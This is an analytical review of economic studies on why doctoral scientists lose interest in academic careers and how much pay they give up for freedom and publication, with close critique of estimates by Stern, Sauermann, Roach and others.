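Advisers do not seem to be putting students off research professorships. Students reported that their labs and departments strongly encouraged these posts far more often than any other career. A few felt that teaching or industry was discouraged, especially in the life sciences, where the smallest share of graduates among the three fields obtained tenure-track posts. A later study, *The Changing Landscape of Doctoral Education in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics*, found that only 33.8 percent of doctoral students ranked a research career highest for themselves, but 78.9 percent thought their adviser would rank it highest for them. Students may misjudge their advisers, but if recommending a career were enough to create a taste for it, interest in research careers should have risen.

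Besides getting advice, students see what their advisers do all day. Roach and Sauermann (2017), in *The declining interest in an academic career*, suggest that many students discover that professors spend much of their time raising money and running a lab rather than doing experiments. Seeing this could lead a student to dislike the job that everyone around her recommends.

### The same students three years later

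In 2013, Roach and Sauermann resurveyed 854 science and engineering students from the 2010 survey to see how their individual views had changed. The students were in their first or second year in 2010 and their fourth or fifth in 2013. Both times, Roach and Sauermann asked them how attractive they found a research professorship, putting job availability aside.

In 2010, 80 percent found it attractive or extremely attractive. By 2013, 55 percent of all the students had kept that interest, 25 percent had lost it, 5 percent had gained it, and 15 percent had never had it. The overall share fell from 80 to 60 percent, and nearly a third of those who began interested lost interest. Among the students who lost interest, the average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.2 out of 5.

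The decline in interest differed by field and citizenship. Half of the chemists who started out interested lost interest, but fewer than a fifth of the computer scientists did. Among all American citizens in the survey, 27 percent lost interest, compared with 16 percent of foreign students. Only 40 percent of the eligible students answered the second survey, in 2013, but their career interests in 2010 did not predict who would answer once Roach and Sauermann controlled for citizenship and year of study.

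They then tested several explanations by comparing students who kept their interest with students who lost it. The table shows each group's answers in 2010 and 2013.

| | Kept interest | Lost interest |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance that a PhD in their field finds a research professorship | 49% → 34% | 49% → 29% |
| Think research funding is readily available | 38% → 15% | 36% → 15% |
| Interested in basic research | 92% → 92% | 87% → 53% |
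| Freedom to choose projects is important | 92% → 88% | 86% → 61% |
| Interested in commercialising research | 42% → 38% | 44% → 55% |
| Income is important | 79% → 80% | 78% → 80% |
| Own research ability (0 to 10) | 6.4 → 7.0 | 6.0 → 6.0 |
| Publications | 1.0 → 2.7 | 0.8 → 2.3 |

Pessimism about the job market does not appear to explain why some students lost interest in an academic career. Their expectations about academic jobs fell, but so did those of students who stayed interested, and the difference between the two declines was not statistically significant. Roach and Sauermann also considered whether falling expectations might have discouraged only students whose initial interest was weaker. Nearly 40 percent of students who had first called the career "attractive" lost interest, against 22 percent of those who had called it "extremely attractive", but changes in job expectations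 did not predict who would lose interest in either group.

The survey told students to ignore job availability, so those who still wanted to be professors but had given up hope of it should have counted as interested. If students followed that instruction, the result shows that many lose interest in the job itself. It can't show how many leave academia because there are too few posts, and Roach and Sauermann say that the job market almost certainly keeps out some who would like to stay.

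Changes in taste fit the pattern much better. Students who kept their interest in a professorship were as interested in basic research in 2013 as in 2010, while among those who lost interest in a professorship, the share interested in basic research fell from 87 to 53 percent. With the other explanations held constant, a one-point rise in interest in basic research on a five-point scale roughly halved the odds of losing interest in a professorship rather than keeping it. A one-point rise in the importance of freedom cut those odds by a third. Changes in how much students cared about income made no detectable difference.

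Roach and Sauermann also tested whether students liked basic research as much as ever but no longer connected it with being a professor. A liking for basic research went with a liking for the academic career about as closely in the 2013 survey as in the 2010 one, and the same was true of a liking for freedom. It seems that some students' tastes had changed instead.

Students' interest in basic research and freedom fell less than their interest in becoming professors. Of the students who lost interest in a professorship, 53 percent still found basic research interesting and 61 percent still thought freedom important. When these students are combined with those who stayed interested, roughly 90 percent were keen on basic research in 2010 and 80 percent in 2013, and the share who valued freedom fell by almost the same amount. Over the same period, 31 percent of the combined group lost interest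 in an academic career. Students who give up on becoming professors may therefore still take a taste for science to a company or a government lab.

Students who kept their interest also became more confident in their research ability, while those who lost it did not, although both groups had published more papers. Changes in the number of publications did not predict who lost interest. Students' confidence seems to have mattered more than their publication records, but publications are a crude measure of ability, since a co-authored paper from a big lab may be weak evidence of each author's talent.

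Roach and Sauermann caution that these findings don't show what caused what. A student who chooses to work for a company may then decide that basic research was never that appealing, in which case the change of plan came before the change of taste. Two surveys three years apart can't show which came first. Students' own memories wouldn't settle the question either. In *A Retrospective Analysis of Career Outcomes in Neuroscience*, people who now worked outside academic research mostly recalled that research-focused academia had appealed to them most at the start of the PhD. They recalled being most interested in the kind of job they now held by the end of it, but they may have adjusted that memory to fit the job.

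The two groups already differed slightly in 2010, when students who would later lose interest were 5 points less likely to be keen on basic research. By 2013 the gap was 39 points, so most of it came from changes during the PhD rather than from selection. If this was socialisation, it was an unusual kind, because students in similar programmes moved apart. A programme that simply taught academic values would have moved them all in the same direction. The PhD may instead have let students find out how well the work suited them, since students who have done very little basic research are partly guessing when they say they love it.

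### Whether early lab work creates the taste

If a few years of research can put people off, a few months might also attract them. Comparing undergraduates who have worked in a lab with those who haven't can't test this, because students who already like research are the ones who apply for lab jobs. *Exposure to Science and Scientific Careers* (Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff, 2025) avoids this problem by using increases in states' minimum wages.

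When a state raises its minimum wage, undergraduate assistants cost more, and a professor on a fixed grant may hire fewer of them. Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff compared changes over time in places where the minimum wage rose with changes over the same period in places where it didn't (a difference-in-differences design). The wage increases cut the number of undergraduates employed in labs by 7.4 percent. Undergraduates exposed to the increases graduated with 18.1 percent fewer quarters (academic terms of about three months) of lab experience.

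They then used the wage increases as an instrumental variable, an outside event that changed how much lab work students did but was unrelated to how much they liked science. They estimated that one fewer quarter in a lab lowered a student's chance of going on to doctoral education by 7 percentage points and of working in the life sciences industry by 2 points. The effect was largest for quarters lost early in college.

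This is better evidence that exposure matters than any of the surveys provide, because a student's love of science can't have caused a state to raise its minimum wage. But Ganguli and Murciano-Goroff measured careers, not tastes. A student who spends three months in a lab may come to love research, but she may also learn techniques, make contacts and earn a good reference, any of which would help her into a doctoral programme. The effect may also be larger for these students than for others, since the estimate reflects students whose lab jobs depended on a modest change in wages, and the keenest would probably have found a lab anyway.

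The method also assumes that higher minimum wages affected careers only through lab jobs. Better pay outside the lab could also have drawn students away from science, for instance by making ordinary work more attractive after graduation. But the effects were weaker for students on Federal Work-Study, a government programme that helps pay the wages of students with financial need. This is what one would expect if higher wages affected careers through lab budgets, because those students cost a lab less and so should have been less likely to lose their places when wages rose.

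Early lab work leads students towards a doctorate, while the doctorate leads many of them away from academia. Both can happen because wanting more research training is different from wanting a professor's job. An undergraduate assistant mostly sees lab work and may like it enough to want more training, while a doctoral student also sees the grant applications and committees. As people learn more, their liking for research could grow while their interest in a professor's job falls, though no one has followed the same people from their first lab job to the end of the PhD to check.

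### Career plans after the policy changes of 2025

Career plans can also change abruptly without any change in taste. In early 2025 the Trump administration froze nearly all federal grants and loans in a memo that it later rescinded, cancelled some research grants, laid off staff at science agencies and began revoking some foreign students' visas. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 biomedical doctoral students and postdocs that March. The share who said they were likely to stay in academia was 22 percentage points lower than the share who recalled feeling that way six months earlier, and the share likely to stay in the United States was 21 points lower.

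Azoulay and colleagues describe "barely half" as likely to remain in academia. The Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S.* (2026) and Agarwal's summary for the Association of American Universities, *Study Shows Early-Career Scientists in the U.S. Are Rethinking Their Future*, both give the figures as 66 percent before and 44 percent after.

The earlier figure comes from respondents' memories. According to the Harvard Gazette, the team asked each question twice in the same questionnaire, once about the present and once about six months before. Researchers who feared for their grants may have remembered the earlier period as better than it was, which would exaggerate the fall. The team could check for this because about a quarter of the respondents had taken part in an earlier study of lab management. Before the end of 2024, they had said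 how satisfied they were with having pursued a PhD, and those answers showed no sign that they were misremembering. This makes the 16-point fall in satisfaction more credible, but the check did not cover the question about staying in academia, so the 22-point fall there is based only on recall.

The team had approached more than 13,000 people, so only about 7 percent replied. People upset about the cuts had more reason to answer a short survey about their future, which could make the fall look larger than it was among young biomedical scientists as a whole.

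The fall also can't be compared directly with the 20-point decline that Roach and Sauermann found over three years of the PhD. They told students to put job availability aside, while Azoulay and colleagues asked how likely people were to stay, which depends on whether they expect a job and a grant. A postdoc who loves basic research as much as ever might answer "unlikely" because she thinks nobody will pay for it. The survey therefore gives no reason to believe that young scientists' taste for science weakened in six months. More importantly, it suggests that people with that taste may not be able to act on it.

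Sadun accepts that people don't always follow through on such plans, and the survey can't show how many have left. If many do, the professors who remain could differ from earlier ones even if nobody's taste for science has changed. Those who leave may not be the least committed. Agarwal reports that the intention to stay in the United States fell more among foreign researchers than among Americans, and in the 2013 survey 68 percent of foreign students had kept their interest in academic careers, compared with 51 percent of American citizens. American universities could therefore lose some of the people who most want to work in them, though this is an inference from two different surveys.

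## How much pay scientists give up for freedom and publication

If scientists value freedom and publication as much as they say, employers that offer both should be able to pay them less. Stern estimated from young biologists' job offers that companies that let scientists publish pay about a quarter less. Most later work on the question starts from that figure, but it is less reliable than it looks. Estimates made since then by other methods range from scientists giving up no pay for freedom or publication to hardly any salary being enough to make up for losing them.

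### How ability hides the discount

Letting a company's scientists publish and pursue their own research affects their pay in two opposite ways. Scientists like such freedom, so they accept lower pay, which Stern calls the preference effect. Their pay can also rise through what he calls the productivity effect, because the company hears about discoveries sooner and its scientists may bargain for a share of the gain.

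In an invented example, an ordinary biologist is worth $60,000 a year to a company that keeps its results secret, and competition raises her salary to that amount. She values publishing and choosing her own projects at $15,000 a year, so an open company could pay her $45,000 and leave her just as happy. If openness also makes her work worth $20,000 more to the company, and she can bargain for a quarter of that, the open company pays her $50,000, which is $10,000 less than the secretive one.

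In Stern's model, the salary at an open company minus the salary at a secretive one is

*q* × (*s* × *G* − *T*)

where *T* is what openness is worth to an ordinary biologist ($15,000 in the example), *G* is what it adds to the value of her work ($20,000), *s* is the share of that gain she can bargain for (a quarter), and *q* is her ability, which is 1 for an ordinary biologist. The open company pays less whenever *T* is larger than *s* × *G*.

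Stern multiplies everything in the bracket by ability because he assumes openness matters more for better scientists. They win more races for credit, so they gain more from publishing. Researchers elsewhere also invite them to better conferences and work with them more readily, so their employers learn more too. An outstanding biologist with a *q* of 1.5 would earn $90,000 at the secretive company and $75,000 at the open one.

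Openness also costs a company money for conferences, staff who vet papers, and research that the scientists choose themselves. Suppose it costs $36,000 a year per scientist. Opening up would bring the company $30,000 a year from an ordinary biologist ($10,000 in saved salary and $20,000 in research) and $45,000 from an outstanding one ($15,000 in saved salary and $30,000 in research). Companies that expect to attract outstanding scientists therefore open up, and the others stay secretive. But companies choose their policies before they know whom they will hire, so some biologists get offers from both kinds.

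| | Secretive company | Open company |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary biologist | $60,000 | $50,000 |
| Outstanding biologist | $90,000 | $75,000 |

Every biologist in the table would take a pay cut of a sixth to work at an open company. But data only on who works where would mostly show ordinary biologists earning $60,000 at secretive companies and outstanding ones earning $75,000 at open companies, so openness would seem to come with 25 percent higher pay.

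Scientists' pay varies so much that even a slight tendency for open employers to hire better people could hide a large pay discount. Stern's biologists all had doctorates, but he estimated that one at the 75th percentile could earn nearly 40 percent more than one at the median.

### What the biologists' offers showed

The multiple-offer method removes these differences by comparing offers made to the same person. The pay cut of a sixth in the table above comes from comparing each biologist's own two offers. Economists had previously tried to do this by following people who changed jobs. Stern objected that those people may have been unusually poor fits for their old jobs, or may have gained skills that raised their pay, whereas everyone who finishes training has to look for work.

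He recruited biologists between June 1998 and June 1999 through four research institutions, two job fairs and a website. On average they were 34 years old, had applied for about 16 jobs and had waited just over four months for a first offer. Some ranked their offers without reporting the salaries, so the salary analysis covers 123 of the 166 offers. The average salary was about $62,000.

The table shows how permission to publish relates to salary. Stern used the natural logarithm of salary, so his coefficients are in log points. The last column converts them to percentages. The true figure plausibly lies within about two standard errors of each estimate.

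| Comparison | Coefficient | Standard error | Difference in pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| All offers, ignoring who received them | +0.03 | 0.18 | +3% |
| Each biologist's own offers | −0.27 | 0.11 | −24% |
| Also allowing for promotion prospects, bonus and stock options | −0.24 | 0.10 | −21% |
| Also allowing for those and the type of employer | −0.18 | 0.10 | −16% |
| The same, without academic offers | −0.14 | 0.08 | −13% |

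Permission to publish seems to make no difference to pay in estimates without individual fixed effects, but is associated with a large discount once they are included. Stern interprets the change of 0.30 as the amount by which ability had hidden the discount. That may be right, but the estimate without fixed effects is so imprecise that it is compatible with anything from a discount of more than a quarter to a premium of nearly half. The change of sign alone therefore doesn't prove much about ability.

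A coefficient of −0.27 means that the open employer's salary is *e* to the power of −0.27, or 0.76, times the secretive employer's, which is a discount of 24 percent. Stern's paper gives several other figures:

- The abstract has open firms paying 25 percent less. Stern doesn't show how he got this, but it is close to the 24 percent.
- The introduction has firms that forbid publishing paying 25 percent more. This is not the same thing, because someone who earns 25 percent more than a colleague has a colleague who earns only 20 percent less. Correctly converted, the premium for giving up publication is 31 percent.
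- The discussion of the main result says 27 percent, which treats log points as percentages. This works well for small coefficients but exaggerates large discounts.
- The conclusion says 20 percent, which comes from another question. Stern had asked the biologists to rate each employer's incentives to publish from 1 to 5. Among non-academic offers, salary fell by 0.05 log points for each step, or 0.20 over the four steps. He adds that 20 percent is about the median of all his estimates.

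### Ten offers

The estimate for publication has a more serious weakness than the choice of percentage. Stern knew whether the employer allowed publishing for 116 offers, and only about ten of those offers did not allow it. A biologist whose offers all allowed publishing adds nothing to the estimate, so the 24 percent depends on at most about ten people who had offers of both kinds. If two of the ten employers that barred publishing had paid 50 percent more because they were in expensive cities, that could account for roughly 0.08 of the 0.27.

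Without the academic offers, the discount falls to 13 percent, and the data are also compatible with no discount. The larger figure may therefore partly reflect other differences between universities and companies, such as job security and teaching. The 84 remaining offers may still include academic jobs at medical centres. Stern's text counts these centres as non-academic, but the notes to his tables say he left them out, and 84 offers look like too many for a sample without them.

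His evidence about freedom is better. He also asked whether each job would let the biologist continue her current research, and 46 percent of offers did, so the comparison doesn't depend on a handful of employers. Across all offers, these jobs paid about the same as others. Among offers to the same biologist, they paid 22 percent less (a coefficient of −0.25, with a standard error of 0.07). The gap between the two estimates is too large to put down to chance easily, so the evidence that ability hides the discount is stronger for freedom than for publication.

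When Stern put freedom to continue one's research and permission to publish into one calculation, along with publishing incentives and equipment, the freedom was associated with about 16 percent lower pay (a coefficient of −0.17). The coefficient for permission to publish shrank to −0.06 and could easily be zero. Stern stresses that the measures are hard to separate because employers that offer one tend to offer others. After he allowed for promotion prospects, stock options and the type of employer, the discount for freedom fell to about 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

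Stern also found that offers with stronger incentives to publish paid less, whether or not he compared offers made to the same person, so differences in scientists' ability were not masking that discount. Offers with cutting-edge equipment paid more across the whole sample, perhaps because rich employers can afford both, but not among non-academic offers.

Stern also used the biologists' rankings of their own offers to test whether freer jobs paid less, allowing for how well each job fitted the biologist's training, its effect on her career and the research funding available. An offer that ranked one place higher for freedom to choose projects ranked about 0.4 of a place lower for pay. Among non-academic offers the estimate was about 0.3, but it was too imprecise to rule out zero. Like the salaries, the rankings suggest that freer jobs pay less, though they can't show how much less.

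### The published version of 2004

Stern published the study in *Management Science* in 2004 with somewhat different figures. According to *Scientific workforce*, Williams's 2015 lecture notes for an MIT course, the published version uses 164 offers to the same 66 biologists, down from 166 offers in the working paper. Janger and Nowotny mistakenly give 164 as the number of biologists. The published version also combines permission to publish, incentives to publish and freedom to continue one's research into a single index, which is sensible because the three are hard to separate.

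With controls, the main coefficient is −0.19. Williams describes this as a 20 percent discount, although the exact conversion gives about 17 percent. Stern's published abstract no longer gives a percentage. It reports a negative relationship between pay and science, which holds among non-academic offers and depends critically on comparing offers made to the same person.

The published version also tests two assumptions behind the method. The first is that all offers are equally serious, since an employer who doesn't expect an acceptance may not offer its best salary. Stern compared the offers that biologists accepted with those they turned down and found little sign of a problem. He also found that people with only one offer were offered similar jobs to people with several, which makes it more plausible that the discount applies beyond the 66.

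The estimate also assumes that open employers are no better than others at recognising talent, which is harder to test. If they are better, perhaps because their scientists know the candidates' work, they may make fewer but more generous offers. Openness would then look better paid than it is, and the true discount would be larger than the estimate.

Even a precisely measured discount would not show why scientists accept it. Williams points out that they may want publications to show future employers how good they are. A biologist who takes $10,000 less for three years and then gets a much better job because of her papers may lose no pay over her lifetime. Stern tried to account for this by controlling for promotion prospects and, in the rankings, for the effect on careers. These controls help, but they rely on a new recruit's guess about how a job will affect her career.

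Sauermann and Roach argue that a firm can rely on paying scientists less if they value open science for its own sake, but that scientists who publish to advance their careers may later ask for higher pay or leave.

The discount also complicates the claim that openness makes companies more productive. Earlier research had found that drug companies with strong publishing incentives were about 40 percent more productive in research. Stern calculated that a company paying its scientists 20 percent less, a discount he took as typical of his estimates, could hire nearly 15 percent more of them for the same budget if salaries made up two thirds of its research costs. By this rough calculation, lower pay could account for more than a third of the apparent advantage.

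### The price of taking orders

Philippe Aghion, Mathias Dewatripont and Jeremy Stein used Stern's finding as an assumption in their model in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (2008). In the model, which Williams sets out step by step, universities let scientists decide how to pursue an idea, while companies tell them to use whatever approach is most likely to lead to a product.

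A scientist who joins a company doesn't know in advance whether she will like the approach that it imposes. Call the chance that she would have chosen it anyway *α*, and the money that would make up for having to follow an approach she doesn't like *z*. If *R* is the least she would accept for work she likes, then

university salary = *R*

company salary = *R* + (1 − *α*) × *z*

For example, if *R* is $60,000, *z* is $30,000 and *α* is 0.6, the scientist has a 40 percent chance of disliking the company's approach, so the company has to offer her 0.4 × $30,000, or $12,000, on top of the $60,000. She would earn $72,000 at the company and $60,000 at the university, so she gives up one sixth of the company salary to keep control.

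The pay gap depends on how much she dislikes taking orders and on *α*, the chance that she would choose the company's approach anyway. It falls to $3,000 if she would choose that approach nine times out of ten, and rises to $24,000 if she would choose it only twice out of ten. Two scientists who value freedom equally could therefore face very different pay gaps if companies in one scientist's field happen to want the work that interests her. So a small pay gap is weak evidence that a scientist cares little about freedom.

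Stern's estimate for continuing one's own research comes closest to this model, because the model is about control, not publication. Whether to use 22 or 10 percent is less clear. The model explains a difference between universities and companies, so adjusting for the type of employer removes some of what it is meant to explain. Without that adjustment, however, the estimate also includes the effects of every other difference between the two.

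The model also assumes that every scientist dislikes taking orders equally, which keeps the algebra simple but fits badly with surveys in which scientists differ a great deal. It treats university scientists as having complete control over their research, which leaves out the grant committees that influence what they can afford to do.

### Belgian universities and companies

The most direct way to measure how much pay scientists give up for an academic career is to compare what academics earn with what they would earn in a company. Benjamin Balsmeier and Maikel Pellens did this in *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, using a survey of people with doctorates in Belgium. From 7,160 responses, they kept those of 1,245 natural scientists and engineers with a single full-time job, 486 in universities and 759 in companies.

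The academics earned 28 percent less on average than the industrial scientists. To account for who chooses each sector, Balsmeier and Pellens matched each academic with industrial scientists who had similar characteristics in the survey. This reduced the gap to 13 percent, so more than half of it came from differences between the people in the two sectors.

These controls reduced the discount, while Stern's made one appear, but the two results are compatible. In Stern's data, good scientists seem to have received better offers of every kind, including freer ones, which hid the discount. In the Belgian data, the industrial scientists must on balance have had more of the measured characteristics that go with high pay, which exaggerated the discount. Matching can't account for characteristics that a survey doesn't measure. The 13 percent figure therefore understates what academics give up if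 universities attract people whose unmeasured talent could have earned them unusually high salaries elsewhere, and overstates it if companies attract people with unmeasured commercial skills that academics lack.

Balsmeier and Pellens also estimated what each academic could earn in a company. The estimate was higher for those who spent more time on development, meaning work towards a finished product, and lower for those who spent more time on research. An academic who only wants to do research therefore gives up less pay by staying at a university. The gap could be smaller still, because the estimate is for an average company and she might choose one that offers more freedom and lower pay.

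Balsmeier and Pellens found that the link between a research orientation and pay was stronger among scientists with a strong taste for science, which fits the idea that people accept lower pay for work they like. But they measured that taste by whether people said they were motivated by intellectual challenge, independence and contributing to society. They didn't ask about publishing or recognition, so their result is better evidence about freedom than about credit.

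### Each scientist's own price

Market comparisons produce an average, but individual scientists can be very far from it. Sauermann and Roach surveyed about 1,900 PhD candidates for their 2014 study. Over a third of those most interested in industry jobs wanted no extra pay to give up publishing, while some candidates would not have given it up for almost any salary.

Candidates in the survey asked for more pay to give up publishing if they cared more about recognition from peers or about contributing to society, and for less if they cared more about money. The taste for science predicts this pattern, but the same respondents reported both their motives and the pay they would want, and someone who presents herself as devoted to science may do so in every answer.

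Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who were training at top institutions, wanted a larger pay premium to give up publishing. They also wanted higher salaries for jobs that allowed it. These results support Stern's explanation of why the discount is hard to see. The best scientists will give up more pay to publish, but they earn so much more in general that an open company still pays them more than a secretive one pays an ordinary scientist. Sauermann and Roach reached this conclusion with a different method and many more people than Stern, though part of it depends on candidates' own opinions of their ability.

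The results give less support to another of Stern's assumptions, that scientists of equal ability have the same taste for science. Under that assumption, the market discount is also the amount of pay each of them would give up. But if a third of a group would give up nothing, the discount is a poor measure of what almost anyone in it would give up.

### What academics want from their employers

University scientists also trade pay against other things, although most can already publish what they like. In an experiment by Janger and Nowotny with more than 10,000 researchers, early-career researchers preferred jobs that combined early independence with the prospect of a permanent post. Established researchers preferred jobs that let them easily take up new lines of research and did not require them to continue the previous professor's.

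Besides freedom, both groups valued salary, good colleagues, available grants and a balance between teaching and research. Established researchers also liked salaries set by a public scale with some performance pay, and research money from the university itself. These results show that researchers care about freedom after allowing for pay, but any estimate of its value in money would be unreliable because the survey didn't tell respondents the currency.

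A worse quality of life in the job's country deterred researchers, but a better one did not attract them. If scientists respond to freedom in the same way, estimates of the pay they give up for it would be higher in studies of people already used to publishing, such as postdocs, than in studies of people who have never had the chance.

Janger and Nowotny think that American research universities, with their tenure-track posts, are more likely than European ones to offer the jobs researchers find most attractive. If those universities also pay more, a comparison across countries would make freedom appear to come with higher pay, as the comparison across biologists did before Stern accounted for ability. Here, differences in employers' wealth rather than in scientists' ability would hide the pay that scientists give up for freedom.

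The median American professor surveyed by Bertolotti and colleagues would give up 10 cents of salary for each extra dollar of research funding, and $68 to do one hour less of administrative work. At these rates, 20 fewer hours of administration a month would be worth about $16,000 of salary a year, and an extra $250,000 of research funding over five years would be worth $5,000 of salary a year.

Professors who would give up salary for research funding, which they can't spend on themselves, may have reasons other than a love of research. A grant can lead to a promotion, and guaranteed funding saves a professor from writing applications. Professors could also use time freed from administration for either research or leisure. Those with higher hourly earnings would pay more to be rid of administration, which suggests that they valued time in general and not only time for science.

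Bertolotti and colleagues use the answers to infer how productive professors believe they are, reasoning that someone who expects to turn a grant into major discoveries should give up more salary for it. They estimate that, within a major field, a professor at the 90th percentile is about 52 times as productive as one at the 10th.

To reach that number, Bertolotti and colleagues have to assume that professors who are alike in measured ways get the same satisfaction from the same amount of research. If one professor loves research more, she will also pay more for a grant, and the model will count her love of research as productivity. They acknowledge this limitation and regard their estimates as upper bounds. So we can't tell from the survey how much of the sacrifice comes from taste, and part of the large spread in productivity might be a spread in how much professors care about science.

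### Why the estimates differ

The table lists the main estimates, with Stern's converted to percentages.

| Source | What the scientist gets for less pay | Estimated sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Stern, 1999 | Permission to publish | 24% of salary, or 13% without academic offers |
| Stern, 1999 | Continuing her own research | 22%, or 10% with full controls |
| Stern, 2004 | A science-oriented employer | 17% |
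| Balsmeier and Pellens | A university job instead of a company job | 13%, or 28% before controls |
| Sauermann and Roach, 2014 | Publishing while at a company | From nothing to almost any amount |
| Bertolotti and colleagues, 2025 | Research funding | 10 cents per dollar |
| Bertolotti and colleagues, 2025 | Less administration | $68 per hour |

Much of the disagreement is about what scientists get in return for lower pay. A company that allows publishing may still choose its scientists' projects, while a university job combines freedom with teaching, committees, and sometimes a permanent post. The two figures of 13 percent therefore match by coincidence. Stern's is the pay scientists give up for permission to publish outside academia, and the Belgian one is the pay they give up for an academic job as a whole.

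The estimates also come from different groups of scientists. Stern's biologists were finishing postdoctoral fellowships, so they had already chosen several more years of research after their doctorates, and he suggests that biologists may be an extreme case. Sauermann and Roach's candidates who were most averse to publishing were those heading for industry. People who have stayed in research longer probably have a stronger taste for it, though some postdocs may just be waiting for a better job.

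Another source of disagreement is the gap between what an individual scientist would accept and what the market pays. Suppose 40 of 100 chemists don't care about publishing. The 41st would want an extra $500 a year to give it up, the 42nd $1,000, and so on up to $30,000 for the 100th. The average for all 100 is about $9,000. But if companies that don't allow publishing have only 30 jobs, they can fill them with chemists who don't care and pay nothing extra. If they have 60 jobs, they need 20 chemists who do care, and the last of those wants $10,000. Unless the companies can tell the chemists apart, they have to offer all 60 the extra $10,000.

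The market discount can therefore be zero or $10,000 for the same chemists with the same tastes, depending on how many employers insist on secrecy.

This makes Stern's figure for publication rather puzzling. Only about one offer in eleven in his sample forbade publishing. If a third of the scientists interested in industry would have accepted such a ban without extra pay, these few employers should have been able to find staff without paying 31 percent more. Perhaps they couldn't tell which candidates were indifferent to publishing, or wanted the kind of biologist who gets several offers and cares about it more than most. Or perhaps those ten or so employers paid well for other reasons. There are too few of them to tell. The estimate for continuing one's own research doesn't raise the same puzzle, because about half the employers didn't allow it.

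A secretive company may save on salaries by recruiting only scientists who don't care about publishing. Sauermann and Roach warn that its research may be weaker as a result, because the scientists who care least about publishing also tend to be less able.

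## Whether motives predict research output

A company that saves on salaries by hiring scientists who don't care about publishing gets worse research as a result only if scientists' motives affect what they produce. The fullest test is Sauermann and Cohen's study of 1,707 company researchers, which compared how important they rated different motives in 2001 with the number of US patent applications they reported in 2003 for the previous five years. Those who cared more about challenge and independence reported more patents, and so did those who cared more about salary. Neither link is likely to be due to chance, but it is much harder to show that the motives led to the patents.

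### Patents and stated motives

The researchers' patent counts were very uneven. The average was 3.66 applications, but 40 percent of the researchers had none and only 30 percent had more than three. Sauermann and Cohen therefore used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary far more than chance alone would make them. In this method each motive multiplies the expected number of patents instead of adding to it. The coefficient for challenge and independence, averaged into one score, was 0.391 for each point on the four-point scale. One standard deviation of that score is 0.45 of a point, so a researcher who scores one standard deviation higher has an expected count multiplied by

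*e*^(0.391 × 0.45) = 1.19

which is 19 percent more patents. The comparison is between researchers with the same measured characteristics, including field, industry, size of firm, years since the doctorate, number of people supervised and the quality of the doctoral programme.

The table repeats this calculation for every motive, using Sauermann and Cohen's coefficients. The plausible range covers two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The last column compares people who also worked the same number of hours.

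| Motive, one standard deviation stronger | Difference in patent applications | Plausible range | With equal hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge and independence | +19% | +9% to +31% | +19% |
| Salary | +16% | +6% to +26% | +16% |
| Advancement | +4% | −5% to +14% | +5% |
| Contribution to society | 0% | −10% to +10% | −1% |
| Job security | −6% | −14% to +3% | −5% |
| Responsibility | −11% | −19% to −2% | −12% |

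R&D World's *Want Innovation?*, a news summary of the study, reported that innovators' drive comes primarily from a desire for challenge and independence. The table doesn't support "primarily", because the 19 percent figure combines two motives and its gap from 16 percent is well within the margin of error. An earlier version of the study, on 11,014 scientists and engineers, many without doctorates, did find that challenge mattered more than pay, so the ranking may depend on who is studied.

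The data show no clear link between scientists' desire to contribute to society and their number of patents, but the estimate is fairly imprecise. The data are consistent with a strong desire to contribute going with either 10 percent more patents or 10 percent fewer.

The negative effect of wanting responsibility appears only when the other motives are held constant. People who want responsibility also tend to want challenge and independence (correlations of about 0.40 and 0.43), and when Sauermann and Cohen left out the other motives, responsibility had no significant effect. The 11 percent therefore applies to people who want responsibility more than others with the same desire for challenge. Sauermann and Cohen suspect that such people put their effort into wider duties in the company. The people who wanted responsibility did work longer hours, and they earned no less than others despite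 having fewer patents.

Sauermann and Cohen also tried two other measures of success. One was the number of patents that a company had licensed or turned into a product, which better reflects what inventions are worth. Researchers whose desire for challenge and independence was one standard deviation stronger had about 28 percent more of these patents. The other was salary, which may reflect the help a researcher gives colleagues as well as her own inventions. The same difference in motives went with about $1,800, or 2 percent, more a year. The higher pay fits Stern's view that abler scientists care more about freedom and also command higher salaries, even though scientists tend to give up pay for independence. It also suggests that differences in ability may explain part of these results.

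### A 19 percent difference and a correlation of 0.05

The raw correlation between researchers' patent counts and their ratings of challenge is 0.05. For independence and for salary it is 0.06. Squaring these correlations shows that each rating accounts for less than half of one percent of the variation in patent counts.

This is nearly the same finding as the 19 percent, on another scale. The standard deviation of the patent count is 8.1, more than twice the average of 3.66. A correlation of 0.05 means that a researcher one standard deviation higher on challenge has 0.05 × 8.1, or about 0.4, more patents, which is 11 percent of the average. The 19 percent for the combined score comes to 0.7 of a patent in five years, or about one extra patent every seven years.

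If hiring keener people really produced 19 percent more patents, it would be well worth doing for a company with thousands of researchers. But a manager choosing between two candidates would find their ratings almost useless, partly because the importance scale is so crude. Nothing else in the survey predicts patents well either. The correlation is 0.09 for hours worked and about 0.10 for the number of people supervised.

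A few very prolific inventors also account for about a third of the effect. When Sauermann and Cohen excluded the 39 people (2.3 percent of the sample) who reported more than 20 applications, the coefficient for challenge and independence fell from 0.387 to 0.251, and the 19 percent fell to 12. The effect is still clear among the other researchers, but the full-sample estimate depends partly on these few dozen people, some of whom may have overstated their patents.

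### Hours and the character of effort

The obvious way for a motive to raise output is to make people work more. In the 2008 working paper, Sauermann and Cohen set out a model of how this could happen and of what else a motive might do. Simplified, it is

output = *P* × *f*(*H*)

where *H* is hours of work, *f* turns hours into results, and *P* is how productive those hours are. A researcher works until another hour costs her more than it brings. If she cares more about a reward, each hour brings her more satisfaction and she works longer. But the motive may also change *P*. A chemist who dreads failure may stick to safe ideas that rarely lead to a patent. Her hours then earn her less of what she wants, and if the loss is large enough she will also work fewer of them.

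Sauermann and Cohen could measure hours worked (*H*) because the survey asked people how long they worked in a typical week. The expected number of patents rose with hours up to about 59 a week, where it was 87 percent higher than at 40. Beyond that it fell, but few people worked such long hours (the average was 47), so the evidence for the decline is limited.

If motives affected output mainly through hours worked, their coefficients should shrink once the analysis controls for hours. They barely changed, going from 0.391 to 0.383 for challenge and independence and from 0.280 to 0.282 for salary.

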